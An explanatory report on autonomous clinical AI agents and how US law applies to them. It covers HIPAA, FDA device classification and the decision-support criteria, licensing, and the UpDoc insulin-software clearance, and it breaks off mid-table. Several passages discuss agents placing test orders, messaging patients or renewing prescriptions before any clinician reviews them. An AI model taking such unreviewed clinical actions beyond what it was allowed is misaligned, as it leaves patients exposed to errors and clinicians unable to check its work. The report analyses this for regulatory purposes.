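# Overseeing autonomous AI agents in clinical care under existing US health regulation

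## What clinical AI agents do and which rules reach them

A clinical AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan several steps and act through other systems, rather than only producing text for a person to read. In medicine, it usually acts through the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a health system (a hospital, or a group of hospitals and clinics) keeps its charts, orders and messages. An agent with EHR access can look up a blood result, order the next test, write to the patient and prepare a prescription. American health systems have begun to use such agents, mostly for administrative work. The agents work under older rules that Congress, federal agencies and the states wrote for data contractors, medical devices, licensed professionals and hospitals. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide from the law firm Jones Walker, reports that the United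 States has no single federal definition of healthcare AI and regulates it mainly through existing device, privacy and consumer-protection law.

### How an agent works

Hospitals have long used predictive models such as sepsis scores, which use vital signs and laboratory values from the chart to estimate the risk that an infection is becoming life-threatening. A nurse or doctor reads the score and decides what to do. A chatbot answers questions with text, which also has no effect until a person acts on it.

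An agent may run on the same kind of model as a chatbot. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) separates the foundation model, the general-purpose AI model that supplies language and reasoning, from the agent, which uses those abilities to pursue a goal by dividing the task, calling tools, tracking its progress and revising as needed. Often one company makes the foundation model and another, the developer, makes and sells the agent. Agents also differ from the rule-based software that hospitals already use, which runs fixed logic on structured inputs (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI in Dermatology*). An agent can work from free text and handle situations its makers did not foresee, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do.

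*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on physicians' tasks, shows how a clinical agent works. Each model received an instruction stating its role, the patient, the date and what to deliver, along with 14 tools for working in an EHR. The tools used FHIR, the standard through which commercial EHRs exchange data. Some tool calls only read the record, fetching laboratory results, medication orders or notes. Others write to it, creating a prescription, a test order, a referral, an appointment or a message to the patient. The model isn't given the whole chart and has to request each piece. After each call, the EHR returns data or a confirmation, and the model uses that and everything before it to choose the next call. The run ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. The tasks took 27 tool calls on average.

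There is no clinician in that loop. The agent escalates a case, meaning it hands the case to a human clinician, only if the developer or health system has built in a rule for doing so or the model happens to select escalation as the next step. In a short review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) likewise defines an agent by its planning, tool use and adjustment to intermediate results, and treats human oversight as a safeguard for clinical deployment, not one of the agent's abilities.

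In an invented example that later sections also use, a health system's agent receives 1,000 prescription renewal requests a week. It reads charts, orders overdue blood tests, messages patients, proposes 720 renewals and escalates the other 280. One request is for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium and affect the kidneys.

1. The goal is to settle the request under the health system's renewal protocol. The agent plans what it needs: the current dose, the last visit, the last kidney and potassium tests, and any interacting drugs.
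2. It makes read calls for each. The last potassium test turns out to be 14 months old, and the protocol allows 12.
3. It makes a write call that orders a new test, and checks the EHR's reply to confirm that the order exists and belongs to the right patient.
4. It sends the patient a message explaining where to have blood drawn.
5. When the result arrives, the agent reads it. A normal value leads to a proposed renewal, which waits for a clinician's approval. A high one leads to escalation, with the result attached.

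The renewal is only a proposal, but the test order and the message take effect before any clinician looks at the case. Even at ten calls per request, the agent makes 10,000 calls a week, and most of them leave no record that a busy doctor would open.

An error in one step can affect every step after it. If the agent had misread the date in step 2, it would have skipped steps 3 and 4 and produced a proposal that looked complete for a patient with no recent potassium result. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which a transcription mistake that would once have left an error in a note can, in an agent's workflow, lead to a medication order before a clinician steps in.

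How often agents fail depends on the model and the task. GPT-5.5, the best of the twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested in May 2026, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three of three attempts. If every task had the same 46% chance of success on each attempt, the model would have completed about 10% of tasks three times in a row (0.46³). If it were perfectly consistent, it would have completed 46%. The model therefore completed some tasks reliably and others only on some attempts, even with the same chart. Failures were spread across finding data, reasoning about it and carrying out the action, so there was no single weak point to fix. Developers have released stronger models since, so the 46% figure is already dated. The inconsistency is the more useful finding for anyone testing an agent before purchase, because running each case once would not reveal it.

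### What health systems use, and on what evidence

The best adoption figures cover AI in general rather than agents. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. About 81% used AI, and 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces text. The most common use, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Some other uses were closer to what agents do. 42% of hospitals used AI to generate messages to patients, 32% had a chatbot for patients, and 30% used AI to generate prior authorisations, the requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. The questionnaire did not include agents among its 16 uses, and the figures do not show how much of this software acts without a person's approval.

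Surveys that do ask about agents give very different results. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) reports that only 3% of health system leaders in one survey were actively deploying agents, while about 75% were at the pilot and exploration stage. Microsoft, which sells software for building agents, conducted that research with The Health Management Academy (Microsoft, *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness*). Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 61% of leaders said they were building agentic AI initiatives. Deloitte surveyed 100 people, half of them from health insurers, and "building an initiative" can mean little more than having budgeted for one. Deloitte also found that over 80% of health systems were prioritising agents for clinical operations and care delivery, but that figure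 reflects plans rather than current use.

Neither 3% nor 61% is a usable estimate of how widely AI agents are used in patient care. The 3% figure may well be out of date, because hospitals have adopted generative AI faster than they planned. In 2024, 32% of hospitals had it and another 25% planned to adopt it within a year, which would have brought the total to 57%. The actual figure in 2025 was 77%.

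Chu and colleagues report that agents at Ochsner Health go through primary care doctors' patient lists and contact people about screening, laboratory monitoring and care after discharge. Duke Health plans to use agents for scheduling and care coordination in cardiology. Pennic (2026) reports in *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy* that MUSC Health has extended Emily, a voice agent that works with its EHR, to its retail and specialty pharmacies. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a technical survey, describes the typical arrangement as a constrained agent that retrieves evidence, drafts documents, assembles prior-authorisation packets and proposes actions for a clinician to confirm.

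There is little evidence behind these products. Xu and colleagues mapped 29 clinical agents using published studies and company material, and graded the evidence for each from E0 (no peer-reviewed evaluation) to E3 (a randomised or similar trial showing outcomes that matter to patients). Twenty were graded E0 and nine E1, which means early observation or simulation. None reached E2, a prospective study in a working clinic. Even the E1 count somewhat overstates the evidence, because two of the nine agents, sold by Oracle and Salesforce, are supported only by vendor or press claims. Deployment was concentrated in billing, scheduling and prior authorisation, where errors are easier to undo. Cohere Health reports automatically approving 90% of prior-authorisation submissions, and Xu and colleagues want that figure independently audited.

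Their search ended in October 2025, so the map omits anything launched in 2026. Later reviews had similar findings, though. Fan and colleagues searched up to late July 2026, provisionally included 557 studies, and found that evaluations relied mostly on public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels. In November, Ardic still found little prospective evaluation in routine care.

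Deployed agents had very little freedom, at least until the end of 2025. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users in the United States, held between August and December 2025. Participants described near-total human oversight, and one put current systems at "0% autonomous". The sample is small and was partly recruited through referrals, and the interviews predate the deployments of 2026. Participants also had no common idea of what "agentic" means, a finding that will probably last longer. Technical people meant planning, memory and tool use, while clinicians tended to mean a workflow automated in fixed steps. A buyer therefore learns little from the word and should ask for a list of the write calls the product can make.

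That list depends heavily on the EHR company. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) describes a feature, launched in October 2026, that lets Epic's own AI tools, and agents that customers build with them, perform tasks in other companies' applications. Epic's software is used by 53% of the hospitals in the national survey. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that Epic also plans to let outside agents in that year through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to data and tools, but has not specified which clinical functions they will reach. The functions an EHR exposes are the first practical limit on an agent, but where a function is missing, a developer can have software operate the screens as a human user would. This sometimes gives an agent access to more of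 a workflow than the exposed functions do.

### The five bodies of law

Five bodies of existing law can apply to an agent like the one that handles renewals. Each covers a different subject, has a different enforcer and applies under different conditions.

| Body of law | What it governs | Who enforces it | What triggers it | Where it meets the renewal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | Information | The Office for Civil Rights in the Department of Health and Human Services | A health system, an insurer or one of their contractors handles identifiable health information | The agent opens charts, and its developer's servers process them |
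| Federal device law | Products | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The intended use of the software is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and no exemption applies | The developer sells software that proposes drug treatment |
| State licensing law | People | State boards of medicine, nursing and pharmacy | Someone practises a profession that the state reserves for licence holders | A clinician approves the proposed renewals |
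| Conditions of participation and accreditation | Institutions | The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), state inspectors, and accrediting bodies such as the Joint Commission | A hospital wants payment from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, or wants accreditation | The hospital allows the agent to place test orders |
| Tort law | Harm after the event | Courts, when injured patients sue | A patient suffers an injury and blames negligence or a defective product | A wrong renewal or a missed escalation hurts someone |

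Each set of rules applies independently of the others. HIPAA applies to the renewal agent as soon as it opens a patient's chart, whatever the software is for, and requires an outside developer to sign a contract called a business associate agreement. Whether device law applies depends on the software's intended use. Chambers notes that it generally excludes purely administrative software and clinical decision support that meets four statutory criteria. An agent that books appointments and also proposes drugs falls partly under device law and partly outside it. Hospitals check practitioners' training and grant each one permission for specific clinical acts, a procedure designed for human applicants.

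Licensing law is written for human practitioners. *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) quotes James Hennessy, a health lawyer, who says the rules still require licensed professionals to provide professional medical services. He leaves open how state boards will deal with agents. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would also fit software into a category made for people, by letting certain AI systems count as prescribing practitioners. The bill remains in committee in Congress.

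States have meanwhile passed laws aimed at AI itself, including fourteen in 2025 by the American Medical Association's count. Most concern what patients are told about the software. Texas requires providers to disclose the use of AI in diagnosis or treatment, and California bars AI tools from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. Illinois goes further and restricts what AI may do, though only in therapy, which AI may not deliver independently. A presidential order of December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court, but they remain enforceable in the meantime.

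None of the five bodies of law in the table is built around the agent's individual actions. Suppose the renewal agent treats an eleven-month-old kidney test as recent enough for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and orders no new test. HIPAA governs whether the agent was permitted to use the chart, which it was. The FDA would review the product and its intended use, and Chu and colleagues observe that regulators have historically judged a device for one specific task, whereas an agent performs a range of connected ones. A licensing board would review the clinician who approved the renewal, and CMS would review how the hospital runs its services. A court would hear the case only if the patient was harmed and sued. The laws are least suited to test orders and messages that take effect before anyone reviews them, because no clinician has approved them and the board therefore has no one to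 review.

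## Deciding whether an agent is a medical device

Device law applies to software function by function. FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online tool for developers, defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product. Software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions, and the developer has to classify each one. The renewal agent's developer must therefore decide separately whether booking an appointment, summarising a chart, proposing a renewal, ordering a blood test and writing to a patient are device functions.

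### Intended use and the exclusions

Whether an agent is a medical device depends first on its intended use. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device, among other criteria, as an instrument, machine or similar article, including a component or accessory, intended for diagnosing disease or other conditions, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. This definition covers software for choosing a drug dose, even if its arithmetic is simple, but not software for sending invoices, even if it uses an advanced model.

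The next step is to look for an exclusion. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) and took five kinds of software function out of the device definition. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) covers the first four:

- administrative support of a health care facility, which includes billing, appointment schedules, admissions, population health management and laboratory workflow
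- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease
- serving as an electronic version of the paper chart, if health professionals or staff they supervise created or reviewed the records, the software has federal health IT certification, and the function does not interpret or analyse the records for diagnosis or treatment
- transferring, storing, converting or displaying laboratory results and device data, again without interpreting or analysing them

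The last two exclusions cover little of what an agent does. For example, the renewal agent analyses the record when it works out that a potassium result is too old under the protocol. The administrative exclusion is more promising for developers because it includes the loose phrase "population health management". It could plausibly cover the agents that Ochsner uses for screening outreach.

The fifth exclusion is for clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Software that qualifies is called "non-device CDS". The FDA can bring an excluded function back under device law by a final order, after notice and comment, if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. Software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk category of device, always stays under device law. Where a product mixes excluded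 functions with device functions, the FDA does not regulate the excluded ones but may assess how they affect the safety of the device functions. For example, it could assess a chart summary that is not a device by itself if the agent's treatment decisions depend on it.

The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against some functions that are devices, a policy called enforcement discretion. The Navigator therefore gives one of three results for each function: likely not a device, likely enforcement discretion, or likely the focus of FDA oversight. None of these results is a formal determination.

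### The four criteria for decision support

Section 520(o)(1)(E) excludes a decision support function only if it meets all four of the criteria that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out and interprets:

1. The software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse any of these inputs: a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a laboratory test), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
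2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as peer-reviewed studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, and these concern the prevention, diagnosis or treatment of a disease or condition.
4. Its purpose is to enable that professional to review independently the basis for the recommendations, so that the intent is not for the professional to rely primarily on any of them in diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

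Criterion 1 keeps software that reads scans, heart tracings and gene sequences under FDA oversight, as it has been for many years. The criterion distinguishes raw signals from reported results. Software that works out a potassium level from the electrical response of an assay is a device, while a potassium level of 4.0 mmol/L in the EHR counts as medical information. The renewal agent reads only reported results. A series of results is harder to classify, because the FDA interprets "pattern" as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcription of the guidance, includes two relevant examples. Software that analyses repeated troponin readings over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device, but software that reads a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel and suggests several options for intravenous fluids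 is not. Reading yearly kidney tests should not make the renewal agent a device under this criterion.

Criterion 2 limits the software to information that clinicians can understand and whose relevance is established. The FDA looks for "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. Danzis and Dworkin (2026) observe in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* that rule-based software fits this criterion easily, while systems that draw on complex patterns or proprietary data fit it less clearly. An agent built on a language model has a stronger case for meeting the criterion if it applies a written protocol and cites the rule it used than if it relies on what the model learned in training.

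Under Criterion 3, a professional must make the decision. The FDA interprets this to mean that the software may inform or influence a decision but may not issue "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", or replace or direct the professional's judgement. The FDA defines a health care professional broadly, as anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care, so nurses, pharmacists and technologists all count. An office assistant without such a credential does not count, so a clinic that sends its renewal proposals to one for approval loses the exclusion.

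Criterion 4 is meant to ensure that professionals make their own decisions. The FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and show which information about the patient is missing. In one FDA example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It fails the criterion because the clinician cannot see which inputs it used, how independent the validation data were, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

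Criterion 4 concerns intent, which a developer can show through design and labelling even if clinicians later approve everything unread. In the FDA's examples, the professional has enough time and training to assess the basis for each recommendation. The renewal agent proposes 720 renewals a week, which would take 12 hours to read at one minute each. The guidance doesn't set a volume above which the criterion fails, but a health system that gives one doctor one hour a week to review all the renewals would have trouble arguing that it intended independent review.

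### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published its revised guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The revision changes how the FDA interprets the statute and when it intends to enforce it, but the statute itself is unchanged. The guidance does not bind the agency or the public.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) recall in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that in 2022 the FDA regarded software as a device if it gave the user "a single, specific, selected output or solution" rather than a list of options. The new guidance drops that language. Such software still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. One example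 is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it remains a device that the FDA will oversee.

Some summaries don't clearly distinguish software that is excluded by statute from software that is only under FDA enforcement discretion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes single-recommendation software as potentially non-device CDS, but FDA staff said in a March presentation (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026) that these functions fail Criterion 3 and benefit only from discretion. The difference matters to developers because only Congress can repeal an exclusion, whereas the FDA can withdraw its discretion whenever it revises the guidance.

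The FDA has treated risk scores similarly. Under the 2022 text, a risk score for a specific disease counted as a specific output, and so as a device. The 2026 text lists a tool for predicting future cardiovascular events as an example of enforcement discretion. The tool is again subject to oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours or adds genetic variants with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not say which prediction periods between these two cases would be acceptable.

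The FDA still objects to software for urgent decisions and is still concerned about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, but it has moved both topics from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. It says automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because nothing prompted them. (Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) mistakenly reports that the automation bias discussion is gone.) Cooley complains that the FDA still supports its concern with a single 2004 paper presented to an aerospace institute. That is little support for a rule about medicine, although later experiments on how clinicians use AI provide more.

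Along with the move, the FDA added that it now considers the level of automation, as well as time pressure, when deciding whether a professional can independently review a recommendation. This addition matters more for agents than the change on single recommendations, but the FDA gives no scale for automation. Developers should also check the date of what they read, because FDA's *Step 6*, the Navigator's page on decision support, still gave the 2022 interpretation of Criterion 3 in May 2026.

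### The dispute over the new guidance

Critics of the FDA's 2022 reading reasonably complained that where clinical guidelines pointed to one drug, a developer who wanted to stay outside device law had to show others beside it. Danzis and Dworkin report the objection that this forced developers to build artificial choice into their tools. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the FDA had relied on the plural "recommendations" in the statute, and that many people thought this went beyond what Congress meant. Senator Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate health committee, also accused the agency of adding limits that the statute does not contain. Danzis and Dworkin work at Covington, where Danzis chairs the medical device group, so the two accounts are not independent and both come from industry's side. The objection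 to padding is still right, because a second option that no competent doctor would choose gives the clinician nothing to review. A list of real alternatives is more useful because the clinician at least has to pick one.

Goodman and Morgan, who research clinical AI at the University of Maryland, argue the opposite in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026). They expect many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories to reach clinics without the FDA vetting that the earlier policy would probably have required. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software, also warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Criterion 4 calls for a description of the validation, but it is a weak safeguard because no FDA reviewer reads that description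 before the product goes on sale. There may also be little to describe, since most of the clinical agents Xu and colleagues mapped had no peer-reviewed evaluation.

The policy may also not last, so developers that rely on enforcement discretion should plan for losing it. The FDA issued the guidance without public comment, which its own regulations require for major changes unless the agency finds comment infeasible or inappropriate. Arnold & Porter see no sign that it made such a finding and say the guidance could be challenged under the Administrative Procedure Act, though they add that the FDA might have skipped comment because it considers the changes minor. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary has also spoken of eliminating at least half of the agency's digital health guidances and introducing a new risk-based framework for AI.

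Goodman and Morgan worry most about agents that work independently and call a doctor only for difficult cases. The doctor then learns of a problem only if the AI recognises its own limits, which they consider one of its weaker skills. Their safety concern is sound, but the January guidance did not exempt these agents. Under the text of the statute, an agent that acts alone is unlikely to qualify for the CDS exclusion.

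### Software that acts

The criteria are written for software that presents information to a professional, who reads it and then decides. When the renewal agent orders a potassium test, it makes no recommendation, so the function does not fit Criterion 3. It does not fit Criterion 4 either, because no professional reviews the basis for the order before it takes effect. A review the next day would not satisfy Criterion 4, which concerns a professional's reliance on the software in making a decision, because the agent has already made the decision by then.

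Patient-facing software is easier to classify because the FDA has addressed it directly. The guidance states that software supporting or providing recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. These products do not qualify for the CDS exclusion, although the FDA may decline to enforce the rules against some of them under its other digital health policies. Covington notes that early drafts of the guidance offered enforcement discretion for some consumer tools. The FDA left that out in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026.

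If a software function that places orders fails the CDS criteria, it loses one exclusion, but it is a device only if it also meets section 201(h) and no other exclusion applies. Ordering a test to see whether a drug is harming a patient looks like part of treatment, which section 201(h) covers. But a developer could argue that finding overdue tests is population health management, or that sending requests to the laboratory is laboratory workflow, both of which fall under the administrative exclusion.

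A health system can instead argue that a professional made the decision when the medical director signed the renewal protocol, and that the agent only carries it out. This argument works best when the agent applies a fixed rule, such as a potassium test every 12 months, and works badly when the model chooses which tests a patient needs, since no one approved those choices.

The January guidance resolves neither point. It gives no example of software that places an order, and Covington notes that it does not address AI generally, including AI-generated prescription renewals. In the March presentation, FDA staff repeated that the level of automation matters under Criterion 4 but did not say how much is too much. The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026, which the next section discusses.

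### The renewal agent, function by function

The results below come from applying the test to the example agent. They are interpretations of the statute and the guidance, neither of which contains an FDA ruling on such a product.

| Function | Likely status | Main reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking appointments | Not a device | Section 520(o)(1)(A) lists appointment schedules | Choosing who is seen first, or by whom, from symptoms |
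| Summarising the chart for a clinician | Not a device | The FDA lists patient data summaries as non-device CDS if they meet all four criteria | Analysing scans or heart tracings, or giving no access to the sources |
| Proposing a renewal to a clinician | Enforcement discretion | A single treatment output fails Criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce if it is the only appropriate option | Several reasonable options, with only one shown |
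| Placing a blood test order | Unclear, probably a device | No recommendation and no professional to review it | An FDA statement on standing protocols or administrative software |
| Renewing without review | Device | The software replaces the professional's judgement | Adding real prior review |
| Advising the patient about treatment | Device | The recipient is not a health care professional | Limiting messages to practical arrangements |

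Scheduling is the clearest of these. FDA's *Step 2*, the Navigator's page on administrative software, repeats the statutory wording and gives the result "likely not a device". The function changes if the agent chooses the type of appointment on medical grounds. In the January guidance, FDA applies enforcement discretion to software that sends patients with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a spine surgeon, but treats the same software for acute back pain after an injury as a device. An agent that picks the clinic based on a patient's symptoms is therefore providing decision support, even if its makers call it scheduling.

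A chart summary has to qualify as decision support, because condensing a record involves interpreting it, which the exclusion for electronic charts doesn't cover. Criterion 4 is then the difficult one, because the FDA wants recommendations to be based on inputs that omit no material information. A summary that leaves out last year's high potassium result does not meet that standard. Linking each statement to its source in the chart would help the clinician verify the summary's statements, but would not show what the model left out.

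Whether the renewal proposal falls within the FDA's enforcement discretion depends on the patient. If the patient's blood pressure is controlled and the tests are recent and normal, renewing lisinopril at the same dose may be the only appropriate option, and the proposal resembles the antibiotic example. If potassium is at the top of the normal range, a doctor might renew, lower the dose, change the drug or repeat the test. A proposal that offered only renewal would then fall outside the discretion. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so the developer has to decide which options qualify. The agent could propose a single action in clear cases and list the options in the rest. The guidance gives a similar example of a diagnostic tool that shows several possibilities or just one, depending on the clinical context.

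The FDA's examples of non-device CDS include software that compares the date of a diabetic patient's last haemoglobin A1c test with practice guidelines and reminds a professional to order another. The renewal agent makes the same comparison for potassium tests, but then places the order itself. A health system that wants to avoid uncertainty about whether this makes the agent a device can have it queue the order for a nurse to sign, though this takes up the nurse's time.

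Software that renews prescriptions without review does not qualify for the FDA's enforcement discretion for single recommendations, even if renewal was the only appropriate choice. That policy covers only software that meets the other criteria, including independent review. The FDA's response is harder to predict than the legal classification, because the guidance does not name autonomous renewal as a device function and Utah began a trial of it in the same week the guidance appeared.

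Whether an agent's messages to patients make it a medical device depends on their content. Telling a patient where to have blood drawn is a practical arrangement, but telling them to stop taking lisinopril until a doctor calls is a treatment recommendation. That is comparable to software that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes, which the guidance gives as an example of a device. Similarly, under the FDA's 2019 guidance, apps that help patients organise their health information are not devices if they don't recommend changes to prescribed treatment. An agent that writes free text can send both kinds of message in a single conversation, so the developer has to restrict what it can write. A statement in the manual that the agent gives no medical advice is not enough.

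Escalation should be classified separately, although developers tend to think of it as a safety feature. The FDA accepts a function as non-device CDS when it flags low potassium to a professional prescribing digoxin, a heart drug, using ranges that the laboratory or professional set in advance. An alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is a device because it supports an urgent decision. Potassium high enough to threaten the heart is also an emergency. A routine flag for mildly raised potassium and an alarm for a dangerous level may therefore have different legal status, even if the same code produces both.

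### Agents built in-house and models sold without a medical claim

Hospitals can build their own agents, for instance with Epic's tools. Neither section 201(h) nor section 520(o) exempts software that a hospital writes for its own use. Whether software is a device depends on the purpose of its function, so an in-house agent that renews prescriptions without review is as much a device as a purchased one.

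The duties that follow are less certain. The Act exempts licensed practitioners from registering with the FDA when they make devices solely for use in their own professional practice. That wording fits a doctor who writes a dose calculator better than a health system that runs an agent across forty clinics, and the January guidance does not discuss the difference. A hospital that shares or sells its agent has a weaker claim to the exemption, because it then looks like any other developer. A careful hospital would classify each of the agent's functions as a vendor should and keep a record of its reasoning.

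The maker of a general-purpose foundation model may say nothing about medicine, in which case the model has no medical intended use and is not a device. The FDA applies the same reasoning to general-purpose equipment in the 2019 guidance. It notes that network routers, data storage and computer monitors are not devices when their manufacturers do not intend them for a device function, even though hospitals use them to handle patient data.

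The developer that turns the model into a renewal agent supplies the medical purpose, so its product, including the model, is subject to the full test. The natural reading of section 201(h) is that the developer answers for the finished product and everything in it, although the section also covers components and so might seem to make the model a device as well. The developer is therefore responsible for a part it does not control, since the model's maker may not know about the use and may update the model without notice.

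Leaving medical uses out of a model's official description protects its maker from device regulation only as far as the maker also avoids promoting those uses elsewhere. An earlier FDA policy said that some apps nobody promoted for medical use might still be devices because of the circumstances of their distribution. The agency deleted that sentence in 2019 but kept intended use as the test. A company that disclaims medical use in its terms of service but shows hospital buyers how its model adjusts blood pressure drugs has stated an intended use. If the company makes no such claim and a hospital independently decides to set up the model to renew prescriptions, the medical purpose is the hospital's, and the hospital is responsible for classifying the resulting system.

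## Getting an agent through FDA review

Developers usually need the FDA's permission to sell an agent that has a device function outside the agency's enforcement discretion. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but MedTech Dive reports that most contain no generative AI. Developers of agents therefore have few earlier decisions to follow.

### Choosing a route

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need no application. Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance, and class III devices need premarket approval. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

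In a 510(k) application, the developer names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and shows that its own product is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new product must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Many applications contain no clinical trial, because the developer does not have to show that patients do better with the new product.

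A developer with no usable predicate can request De Novo classification. The FDA then weighs the product's benefits and risks directly. If it grants the request, it creates a new device type and sets special controls, such as particular tests or warnings, that every later product of that type must meet. Later developers can use the first product as their predicate, so the first developer pays for work that makes its competitors' applications easier.

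Premarket approval requires the most evidence. The developer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually through clinical studies of the device itself. An agent that started clot-dissolving treatment for stroke without a doctor's sign-off might need premarket approval.

Suppose the developer of the renewal agent wants it to renew lisinopril without review. The FDA has cleared software that adjusts insulin doses, but renewing a blood pressure drug is a different intended use, so De Novo is the more likely route. An agent that renewed 200 drugs would be harder to get through FDA review, because each drug has its own dangers and monitoring tests, and evidence about one is of little use for another. Before applying, the developer can request written feedback from the FDA through a Pre-Submission.

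### Authorising changes in advance

Developers change software often. Ordinarily, they must submit a new 510(k) for a major change in a cleared device's intended use or for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

A predetermined change control plan reduces the number of new applications a developer must file. The developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results it must get before release, and what new risks the changes could create. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. Congress added the power to approve these plans to the device statute in 2022, as section 515C, although Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020.

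FDA (2025) explained the plan's legal effect in its clearance letter to UpDoc, which makes insulin software. UpDoc doesn't need a new 510(k) for changes that follow the plan. If it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, it needs a new 510(k), and selling the changed device without one is illegal.

The plan works for changes that the developer controls, but less well when a foundation model's maker updates the model without notice. The developer can still plan to rerun a fixed set of tests on each new version, as long as it learns of the version in time. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises developers to negotiate for notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version.

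### How the FDA cleared UpDoc

UpDoc is the most useful precedent for agents so far. The FDA received its application (K253281) on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December. On 25 June 2026, UpDoc announced a clearance for what it called, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, the first software medical device with patient-facing large language models. The consultancy Innolitics cautioned at the time, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), that the announcement might concern a newer clearance, but by August it was citing K253281 as the example.

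The product manages insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes, and only on prescription. It works in four steps:

1. A clinician sets the patient's plan in a web portal. The plan covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them, the glucose targets, and what to do about low or high glucose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking to the part of the software called the UpDoc Agent. A connected meter can also send readings.
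3. A separate part, the Clinical Service, calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan.
4. The patient receives the new dose, or an instruction to eat something sweet, call the clinician or seek medical attention.

If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This escalation is simple and strong because the software doesn't have to assess how serious the symptom is.

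Each adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise, but repeated adjustments can compound. If a plan allowed a 20% increase every three days, the shortest interval UpDoc lists, a patient starting on 20 units could reach about 50 units in 15 days (20 × 1.2⁵). The maximum dose that the clinician enters is therefore an important additional safeguard.

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin titrator from Hygieia that the FDA cleared as K181916 in February 2019. D-Nav already sent dose changes to the patient "without concurrence from the prescriber", according to Hygieia's application, which is reproduced in Innolitics' *d-Nav System*. The table compares the two products as their applications describe them.

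| | d-Nav (2019) | UpDoc (2025) |
|---|---|---|
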